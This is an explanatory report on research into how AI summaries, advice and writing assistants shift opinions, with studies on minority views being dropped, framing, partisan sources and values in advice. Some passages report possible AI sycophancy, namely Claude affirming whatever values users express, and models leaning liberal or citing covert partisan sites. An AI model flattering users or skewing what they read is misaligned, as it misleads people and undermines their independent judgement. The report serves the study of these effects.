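Attribution is easier to overlook. Suppose a summary of the strike reads: "Drivers work eleven-hour shifts. The company claims it cannot afford more staff." If the company's accounts support its claim, both sentences are true and equally well documented, but only the drivers' point reads as settled fact. Standard automatic scores for summaries detect attribution problems poorly because they compare the overall meaning of the summary with that of the source. A summary can leave out one speaker entirely and still score well if someone else made a similar point.

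### How 100 comments become five points

Selection can also change how popular a view seems. Suppose a city asks residents about the strike and receives 100 comments, which a model reduces to five points for the council:

| View | Comments | Points in the summary | Share of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strike should end | 60 | 4 | 80% |
| The drivers are right to strike | 30 | 1 | 20% |
| The city should run the buses itself | 10 | 0 | 0% |

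Even if all five points are accurate, the summary distorts the balance of opinion. The largest group outnumbered the drivers' supporters by two to one in the comments, but the summary gives it four times as many points. It also leaves out the public bus service that ten people wanted, so the council never learns of their view.

A model that keeps only the five most common arguments can produce this result without preferring either side. Suppose the 60 opponents of the strike make four arguments, with 15 people behind each. Among the drivers' supporters, 20 mention the long shifts and 10 mention pay. The remaining ten people all make another argument. The five most common arguments then have 20, 15, 15, 15 and 15 people behind them, and four of the five come from the opponents.

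Lack of space explains only part of the distortion. A five-point summary can't reproduce a 60/30/10 split exactly, because each point represents 20%. But a split of 3/2/0 or 3/1/1 would have given the opponents their 60%, and 3/1/1 would also have included all three groups.

### How fairly models summarise many opinions

Tests on real collections of opinions find a similar but smaller loss. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. On each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans wrote their opinions and said whether they thought most people disagreed with them. The models summarised the opinions, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1.

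Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The tariff gap is substantial, since the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in overall quality. The researchers also used a computer to identify a minority whose opinions had unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked people at random in the same proportions, the gap nearly vanished, so the small size of the minority groups does not explain it.

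However, some of the gap may be reasonable. People who saw themselves as a minority often wrote hesitant answers, such as saying they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which give a summary little to include. One of the unusual answers about AI came from somebody who used it to brew kombucha, a detail that a short summary of 1,000 opinions has little reason to mention. The scoring model is also imperfect, as its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. The study shows a consistent direction across 18 models more clearly than it shows how many legitimate views go missing.

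In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise European Parliament debates. The models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They represented people who spoke languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties more accurately than others. The difference between parties came mainly from leaving out what politicians had said rather than misreporting it, so a reader who checked every sentence of a summary against the transcript would probably miss the difference.

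Telling the model to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not help. Cunningham and colleagues greatly reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle by having the model summarise each speech separately, under headings such as position and argument, and then combine the results. However, the party and language gaps remained. In the study of public opinions, by contrast, the order of the opinions made no meaningful difference. The most likely reason is that its participants wrote short comments while members of parliament give speeches, but nobody has tested this.

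Developers could miss these losses if they check only whether a summary has roughly the right meaning. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research in which systems suppressed minority views even though their summaries were similar in meaning.

### How often summaries change the framing

Human editors also frame the news, so it matters whether models do it more. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC News articles, generated by 27 models, with human-written summaries. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a particular interpretation. For example, a human summary said a study had found that shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described a country "hit by a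 growing scandal".

Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. A linguist then labelled 320 of the summaries and found framing in 77.8% of those that the models had called framed and in 16.3% of those that they had not. The researchers used these two figures to correct the count:

estimated framing rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

By this estimate, people framed 31% of their summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on political news. Nearly all the more capable models had higher framing rates than people on political news, and many also did on health and science. Models given extra training on BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it, which suggests that developers can reduce framing.

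The comparison with people is less reliable than the large sample suggests, because all 320 summaries that the linguist checked came from models, and the correction might not suit human writing. The measure also counts a summary as framed whether it favours the drivers or the passengers, so a high rate does not mean that a model leans one way.

Alessa and colleagues measured framing more narrowly, by checking whether a summary's tone (positive, neutral or negative) differed from that of its source. For product reviews, it differed in 14.5% to 34.5% of cases, depending on the model. The figure of roughly 15% to 35% for framing changes in summaries comes from this result. For news interviews, which matter more here, the range was 21.9% to 26.2%. Another model labelled the tone, and its mistakes can look like changes. If it mislabelled 5% of texts at random, almost 10% of the summaries with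 an unchanged tone would seem to have changed.

Changes in tone also largely cancelled out in summaries of news interviews. GPT-3.5 changed the tone of 24.8% of the interviews it summarised. It turned 11.2% from negative to neutral and 8.6% from neutral to negative, and it hardly ever swapped positive and negative. The share of negative texts therefore fell by less than 3 percentage points. An individual reader could get a misleading impression of an interview even though the average reader's impression barely changed.

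Both studies used models that are now old. Pastorino and Moosavi's summaries came from collections published in 2024, with no models newer than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that summaries from web browsers with built-in AI reduce political bias and negative emotion. These results do not necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. Removing loaded language from a partisan article gives readers a more neutral account, but it would still count as an error in a test that penalises every change of tone. Lee and colleagues had aimed for that kind of change when they tried to train models to turn partisan reports into one neutral summary.

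### Which sources an answer draws on

A chatbot that searches the web also chooses which pages to use before it writes anything. Readers are not very likely to correct a bad choice. Brookings cites research showing that people click on fewer links when a search brings up an AI summary.

In September 2026 Politico Magazine published an audit of the sources chatbots select, by two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The audit covered "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), the analysts took six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified the source as partisan.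 ChatGPT cited them most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%).

NewsGuard chose audit questions that pink slime sites had covered, so the 48.2% applies only when such an article is available, not to political answers in general. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts suggest that this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more. If so, a chatbot with no political leaning of its own could still give readers more left-leaning material, and a campaign could influence its answers just by publishing more articles.

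Some campaigns or their supporters may already be trying this. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT was citing a network of these sites in important congressional races, while Google's products did not promote them. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

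A summary can also omit an important source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers that an Icelandic information service compiled from web searches. None cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. The cause may be technical rather than political, but people who relied on the service would still have missed RÚV's reporting.

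A chatbot's answer can be factually correct but still biased or poorly sourced. Forum AI, a company led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. That means more than half of the election answers failed on bias or sources alone. The 90% figure depends heavily on what Forum AI counts as bias, and a rate this high suggests a strict standard. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to hide factual errors.

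Chatbots did better with foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), another experiment with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly challenged false stories that foreign governments had spread. AI summaries in search results did so less reliably, but still in most cases. Contradicting a well-known falsehood is probably easier than recognising that an accurate article about a local candidate comes from a site that exists to promote him.

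### The experiment with historical summaries

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect on readers, which counts of citations and framed sentences don't measure. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,912 people who were broadly representative of the American population.

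Each participant read summaries of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968, in which the Third World Liberation Front demanded courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the other three: a default version in the role of "a historian and teacher", a liberal version and a conservative version. For the liberal and conservative versions, the researchers gave the model a set of liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

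After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school courses should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
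| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 100, the default summaries moved opinion by about 2.5 points and the liberal ones by about 5. Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one. That makes it sound bigger than it is, because the average moved by only a tenth of a step and happened to cross the halfway mark between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". Still, the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, even though nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone.

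The result for the default summaries is also the least certain. The effect appeared among all readers together, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, possibly because those groups were smaller. The reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of around 0.75, and with some 480 readers per version, a difference of 0.10 is just large enough to detect. In a group a third of that size, the difference would have to be about 0.16. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and it gave moderate support to no effect in each of the three groups. If the default summaries had no effect in any group, they could hardly have had one overall. Either they shifted all three groups slightly, by too little for this analysis to distinguish from zero, or the overall result is partly due to chance. Repeating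 the study with several times as many readers would settle which explanation is right.

The choice of events also limits the findings. Both were protests popular with the left, so a sympathetic account of either would probably move readers in a liberal direction. The researchers checked other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, and found that GPT-4o tended to frame those liberally as well, even without the instruction to act as a historian. But they did not test these extra summaries on readers.

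GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may write differently. Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the shift lasted. The default effect was measured against Wikipedia, so it could be larger or smaller for somebody who would otherwise have read nothing.

### Why the conservative summaries matter for polarisation

The liberal summaries moved liberals by 0.205, moderates by 0.177 and conservatives by 0.190, all in the liberal direction. Conservatives did not react against a text that opposed their views, although some theories of political reasoning predict that they would. The three groups shifted by nearly the same amount, so average opinion moved but the distance between liberals and conservatives barely changed.

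The conservative summaries moved conservatives 0.173 in the conservative direction. The effect on the other groups was not statistically significant, and for liberals the Bayesian analysis strongly supported no effect. If liberals stayed where they were, the gap between the two groups grew by about 0.17, or about 4 points on a 0–100 scale. Giving everybody the same text therefore moved the groups' views on these issues further apart, although the experiment did not measure whether they also became more hostile to each other.

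The distance between liberals and conservatives would grow most if each side read its own version. Liberals would move 0.205 one way and conservatives 0.173 the other, widening the gap by 0.38, or about 9 points out of 100. Shu and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so this total is calculated from their separate results for the two groups.

It is unclear why the conservative summaries persuaded fewer people. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions conflicted with GPT-4o's own leaning, which may have made the text less convincing. If so, the asymmetry comes from the model, and a conservative-leaning model might write conservative summaries that persuade everyone and liberal ones that persuade only liberals. Liberals may instead have already held firm opinions about strikes and school courses. But then the liberal summaries should have had little effect on them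 either, unless people with firm opinions move only towards texts they agree with. Repeating the experiment with the same events and a conservative-leaning model could help to separate these explanations.

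## How advice gives some values more weight than others

People also ask chatbots what they should do, and the answers, like summaries, involve choices about what to include and in what order. Suppose Anna is offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but her partner Ben wants to stay. She asks a chatbot what she should think about. One answer spends its first three paragraphs on the salary and how rarely such offers come up, and ends with a question about how she might help Ben see the benefits of moving. Another starts with the life the two of them have built, then covers what Ben would be giving up, and mentions the salary near the end.

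Both answers cover both sides and leave the decision to Anna. But the first presents Ben's wish as an obstacle to the job, while the second presents the job as a risk to the relationship. Anna may weigh the same facts differently depending on which one she reads.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of a large sample of Claude conversations, users asked what to do about something in their own lives, as Anna did. Of these conversations, 26% concerned work and 12% relationships. Many such questions involve no conflict of values. Someone who asks how to sleep better, for example, mostly wants to know what works. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests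 for personal advice.

### Schwartz's four groups of values

To say which way an answer leans, researchers need a list of the values it could favour. Many use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as goals that people carry from one situation to the next and rank against one another. He sorts them into four groups:

| Group | What it includes | What it might mean for Anna | Focus |
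|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | Independence, novelty | A fresh start in a new city | Personal |
| Self-Enhancement | Achievement, power | Seniority and a higher salary | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Keeping a settled home | Social |
| Self-Transcendence | Care for others, fairness | Ben's happiness | Social |

Schwartz arranges the groups in a circle, with Openness to Change opposite Conservation and Self-Enhancement opposite Self-Transcendence. People find it hard to pursue opposite values at the same time and easier to combine neighbouring ones. The last column of the table divides the circle into a personal half, which covers a person's own interests, and a social half, which covers relations with other people. Neither half ranks above the other in the theory, and "personal" does not mean selfish.

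A person's priorities depend only on how they rate each value relative to the others. Somebody who rates every value 5 out of 6 has the same priorities as somebody who rates every value 3, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating before comparing people.

### Growth against connection in 5,728 dilemmas

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested which values models choose when they have to pick one. They took 5,728 dilemmas, each with two options, from four Reddit advice forums on careers, friendship, questions to men and questions to women. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers sorted the resulting 2,288 values into four groups that roughly match Schwartz's: growth (Openness to Change), achievement (Self-Enhancement), security (Conservation) and connection (Self-Transcendence). In Anna's case, moving might count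 as growth and staying as connection. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels and accepted 92%.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in every dilemma. For each pair of values i and j, the researchers calculated a winning rate:

R(i, j) = dilemmas in which the model prefers i to j / dilemmas in which i and j conflict

A value's overall winning rate is the plain average of its rates against the other three:

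R(i) = [R(i, j) + R(i, k) + R(i, l)] / 3

Suppose growth and connection conflict in 200 dilemmas and a model picks growth in 124 of them. Growth's winning rate over connection is 124/200 = 0.62, and connection's rate over growth is 0.38. If growth also scores 0.55 against security and 0.51 against achievement, its overall rate is the average, (0.62 + 0.55 + 0.51)/3 = 0.56. If connection scores 0.46 against security and 0.42 against achievement, its overall rate is (0.38 + 0.46 + 0.42)/3 = 0.42. The gap between the two overall rates is 0.14.

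The real gaps were similar. The rate for growth was higher than the rate for connection by 0.125 for GPT-4o, 0.159 for DeepSeek's model and 0.199 for Gemini, and connection had the lowest overall rate in all three models. Growth and achievement did not differ significantly. Reversing the order of the two options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so a bias towards the first option cannot explain the result.

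However, the size of the gap depended heavily on the forum. It was between 0.33 and 0.35 in the friendship advice forum but only 0.07 to 0.13 in the forum for questions to women. Perhaps many people who write to a friendship forum have a friend who treats them badly, so favouring connection would mean telling them to put up with it. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with those of human advisers, so the winning rates show only how far the models lean from an even split. Human advisers might lean the same way.

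As with political questionnaires, a model's forced choices may not match what it writes in free text. A model that picks the job when it may reply only "Option 1" or "Option 2" might still spend most of a five-paragraph answer on Ben. Models may also agree less when the values in conflict are more specific. Anthropic gave twelve leading models scenarios of this kind and found many cases in which they handled the conflict differently.

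### What Claude's real conversations contain

Real conversations avoid the forced-choice problem, but they are harder to score. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025, after removing those that mainly called for facts. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had Claude label the values in its own answers and those that users stated. The most common values in Claude's answers were helpfulness (23% of conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%), none of which would help Anna decide.

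Other values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared far more often in relationship advice than elsewhere. The first might direct Anna's attention to her own needs, and the second to Ben's as well. But the labels record only whether a value was present, so they can't show which value got more space.

Huang and colleagues found that Claude mostly went along with the values users expressed. It supported them in 43% of conversations, redirected users towards another perspective in 7% and resisted their values in 5%. About 36% of conversations had no clear values to respond to. Among the rest, Claude supported the user's values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20% of the supportive exchanges but in only 1% of those with strong resistance. A user who says she is ambitious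 will probably get an answer that takes ambition seriously, while a user who puts family first may get a different one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is tact or sycophancy.

Anthropic's follow-up study, *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), compared 309,815 conversations across three Claude models and 20 languages, controlling for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference and often affirmed users' ideas, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and more often raised risks users had not asked about. Answers in Hindi and Arabic were the warmest, and those in English and Russian were the most likely to challenge assumptions.

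These differences were small compared with the variation between conversations. The largest reported difference from the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also concern how Claude deals with people more than which of Schwartz's values it favours. Still, if Anna is already keen on the move, a model that affirms her plan could leave her with a different impression of the job than one that lists its risks.

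### Three chatbots that could not recommend anything

None of this shows whether advice changes the reader's priorities. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested that in *Deflecting the Value Compass* with 200 American adults, and one of their dilemmas closely resembled Anna's. The other two were about an 18-year-old choosing between sports training and the law degree his stepfather wanted, and a 23-year-old about to move out of a home where he cared for a younger sibling. Each set personal values against social ones.

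Every participant worked through all three dilemmas, in varying order. For each one, they wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person concerned and then answered 19 questions about their own values. The first and last rounds involved no AI. In the second round, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to argue for any value or recommend anything. Every conversation began with the same question about what was worth weighing.

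The other 50 people were the control group. In the second round they read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers produced from the same three models' answers. It restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The main measure combined Schwartz's four groups, after subtracting each person's average rating:

personal focus = (4 × Openness to Change + 3 × Self-Enhancement) / 7 − (5 × Conservation + 5 × Self-Transcendence) / 10

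Everyone answered on a scale from 1 to 6. The weights are the numbers of questions about each group, and a score of zero means equal weight on the personal and social halves. In the first round, all four groups leaned towards the social half, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47.

Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by an extra 0.43 points after conversations with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37). The differences between the three chatbots could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the shift came from Self-Enhancement, which covers achievement and status. People rated almost everything a little higher, and achievement and status a good deal higher, but did not report caring much less about others.

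By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the shift had disappeared. The differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was statistically significant. The chatbot groups had fallen back by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group had risen by 0.11, so about a third of the convergence came from the control group's rise. With only 50 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a remaining shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points, but all three differences were close to zero.

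Both the chatbot groups and the control group read text written by AI, so comparing them measures the effect of interacting with a chatbot rather than the effect of AI content. A comparison with people who had read nothing might have produced a larger or smaller shift. The chatbot groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and Rahman and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra thinking, so talking to a friend for ten minutes might have had the same effect.

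The researchers did not report how much of the chatbots' text dealt with personal values and how much with social ones. They suggest that the models passed on a Western emphasis on individual achievement, which earlier studies had found in models' outputs, but the experiment did not test this. They also did not score what participants recommended, so participants may have valued achievement more for a few minutes and still told the person with the job offer to stay with his partner.

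The advice contained traces of the conversations, sharing more words and ideas with the participant's own chat than with someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. Yet advice from people who had used a chatbot was no more alike than advice from the control group, and chatbot users did not converge on one ranking of values. They moved in the same direction from different starting points, much as if everyone on an opinion scale moved up by 3 points.

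### Chatbots that argue for a set of values

Effects lasted longer in other experiments, but in those the researchers had told the chatbot to promote a particular view. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other from consequences, such as saving the most lives. In Anna's case, the first might focus on her promise to Ben, and the second might add up what each of them would gain or lose.

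In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same 20 with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in how strongly they favoured rules and by d = 0.98 in how strongly they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk by about 40% and 25%, to 0.53 and 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The remaining differences are still large for this field.

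The second study, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect extended to politics. After the conversations, participants rated 11 new policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot favoured rules more strongly, and the researchers estimate that this in turn lowered their support for ten of the policies. The ten do not lean left or right as a group, and include freer access to abortion, restrictions on gun ownership, mandatory vaccination and harsher interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules become wary of approving new policies that might do wrong. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect, perhaps because people who agree that outcomes matter can still disagree about what a policy would do.

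*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found effects after two weeks, in a study of 53 young people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. Harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had given any. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted about other things.

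People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has talked to them. The chatbot always pushed in that same direction, so the ratings might have moved that way without it. The comparison scenarios can't fully rule this out, because their ratings started at an average of about 5.5 and had little room to drift towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. The test would have been more convincing if the chatbot had sometimes pushed harsh ratings even higher.

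Chatbots changed moral judgements for two weeks but value priorities for only a few minutes. One likely reason is that both studies with lasting effects asked people again about the same cases they had discussed. A person who has been persuaded to accept a verdict on nepotism can remember it later. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after a new dilemma, which is a harder test. Their chatbots also weren't trying to persuade anyone, and the conversations were short, whereas Lyu and colleagues' participants exchanged an average of almost 50 messages with their chatbots.

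People can also resist a chatbot that argues for a value. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. One was neutral, and the other two appealed to careful use of public money, one to argue for a smaller defence budget and the other for a larger one. On a scale from 1 to 8, average support rose by 0.18 after the case for more spending, but fell by 0.44 after the case for less and by 0.25 after the neutral conversation. Only the case for more spending differed significantly from the neutral conversation.

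Wise and colleagues also read what participants wrote and saw signs of entrenchment, meaning that people held their original view more firmly after hearing the opposite case. They counted 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that wanted more spending, and 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the one that wanted less. The 32 liberals had already chosen the lowest levels of spending. They argued with the chatbot, sometimes angrily, and did not move. The ratings support the idea much less:

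| Participants | Chatbot | Wanted more spending than before | Wanted less than before | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Neutral | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| Liberals | For more spending | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Conservatives | For less spending | 34% | 23% | 43% |

Liberals were no more likely to move away from the chatbot's position than after a neutral conversation, and almost three times as likely to move towards it. Among conservatives, 34% moved away from the chatbot's position, compared with 26% after a neutral conversation, a difference of only three people. The scale could not measure any hardening of views among people already at the end of it, so they may have become more entrenched. The researchers call the study exploratory.

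### When a short-lived shift could matter

A change in priorities that fades within minutes can still affect a society's values, mainly if people make lasting decisions before it fades or if repeated conversations each have some lasting effect.

The first route does not require a lasting change in what people value. If Anna accepts the job ten minutes after closing the chat, she will be living in the other city long after her priorities have returned to normal. She may even come to value her career more after giving up something for it, because people partly infer what they care about from what they have done. But most people take longer over such a decision and talk to their partner first. Among the users who asked Claude for guidance, 22% mentioned also turning to friends, family, professionals or other sources. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anybody's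 mind. The route is more plausible for small decisions made on the spot, such as whether to cancel dinner with a friend to finish some work.

The second depends on how much of each shift survives until the next conversation. Suppose every conversation moves Anna 0.4 points towards personal focus and a fraction r of any existing shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, her total shift approaches

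0.4 / (1 − r)

If r is zero, which fits Rahman and colleagues' results, she is back where she started before each new conversation and the total never exceeds 0.4 points. If r is 0.5, the total approaches 0.8, and if r is 0.9, it would approach 4. On a scale from −5 to +5, a shift of 4 points would take somebody with evenly balanced priorities most of the way to the personal extreme, but the effect of each conversation would presumably shrink well before that. Nobody has measured r for ordinary advice. The moral-dilemma experiments imply a value of 0.6 or more over two weeks, but their chatbots argued for one side, and the value applies to cases that people had already discussed.

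To shift public opinion as a whole, chatbots' advice would have to push most people in the same direction, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In one experiment, chatbots from three companies moved Americans the same way, and in another, three models' answers favoured growth over connection. But Claude often supports whatever values its users express, and the warmth and caution of its answers vary by language.

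As with news, the effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces, which for Anna might be a talk with friends. Researchers could measure this by giving the same dilemma to people who discuss it with a friend and people who discuss it with a chatbot, then comparing how many in each group would take the job.

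## How writing assistance changes what people say and think

People also use language models to help them write. Suppose Tom, who takes the bus to work and has no firm view of the strike, starts a post for his neighbourhood's online group with "I think the strike". His phone suggests "is unfair to people who can't get to work any other way". That seems reasonable, so he accepts it and adds a story about walking home in the rain.

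With the assistant's help, Tom has written a post that is more critical of the drivers than the one he would have written alone. His neighbours will read it, and it could influence them even if Tom's own view hasn't changed. Researchers test for this effect by comparing texts written with and without help and showing them to readers. Tom may also have become more opposed to the strike by arguing against it. To test for that, researchers ask writers for their opinions afterwards.

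### Why writing might change the writer

Psychologists have several explanations for the second effect. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm attitude work out what they think partly from what they have said and done. Tom would look at his post and conclude that he must be against the strike. Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their views. If Tom had privately sided with the drivers, he could reduce the discomfort by changing his mind. A third explanation, biased scanning, doesn't require a conflict between behaviour and views. While writing, Tom searched his memory only for reasons to oppose the strike, so those come to mind first when somebody asks his opinion.

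Tom may instead have changed his mind because the suggestion contained an argument he hadn't considered. If so, writing had no effect of its own, and he would have changed his mind just as much by reading the suggestion in a newspaper.

### Experiments with slanted autocomplete

An early test, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). But the researchers had not recorded opinions beforehand,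 and no group only read the arguments, so they could not tell how much of the shift came from the writing.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, March 2026) reports two experiments, on 2,582 people in total, that filled both gaps. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could insert them with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated subjects to hide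 the study's purpose.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. That is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, almost five times the effect of GPT-4o's default historical summaries. A larger effect would be expected, since this assistant was designed to argue for one side. Autocomplete also shifted opinions more than the fixed list.

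For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote anything. They randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the model added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who used the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards the position it suggested, while people who wrote alone did not. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted.

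### How well the explanations fit

Autocomplete had more effect than the list of arguments, so new information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, drew only that conclusion. The later version attributes part of the influence to people putting the biased views into their own writing. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it, because people in the list group saw the arguments once, before writing, while people with autocomplete kept seeing them as they wrote. The greater exposure could explain some of the difference.

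About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, yet the shift appeared among them too. Self-perception theory seems to have trouble explaining this, because people who reject every suggestion can infer their views only from words they chose themselves.

But the suggestions may have changed those words as well. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviewed 19 other people while replaying recordings of their sessions. Suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused to think, and people began to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought about social media. In the 2023 sessions, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent so much time reading its suggestions.

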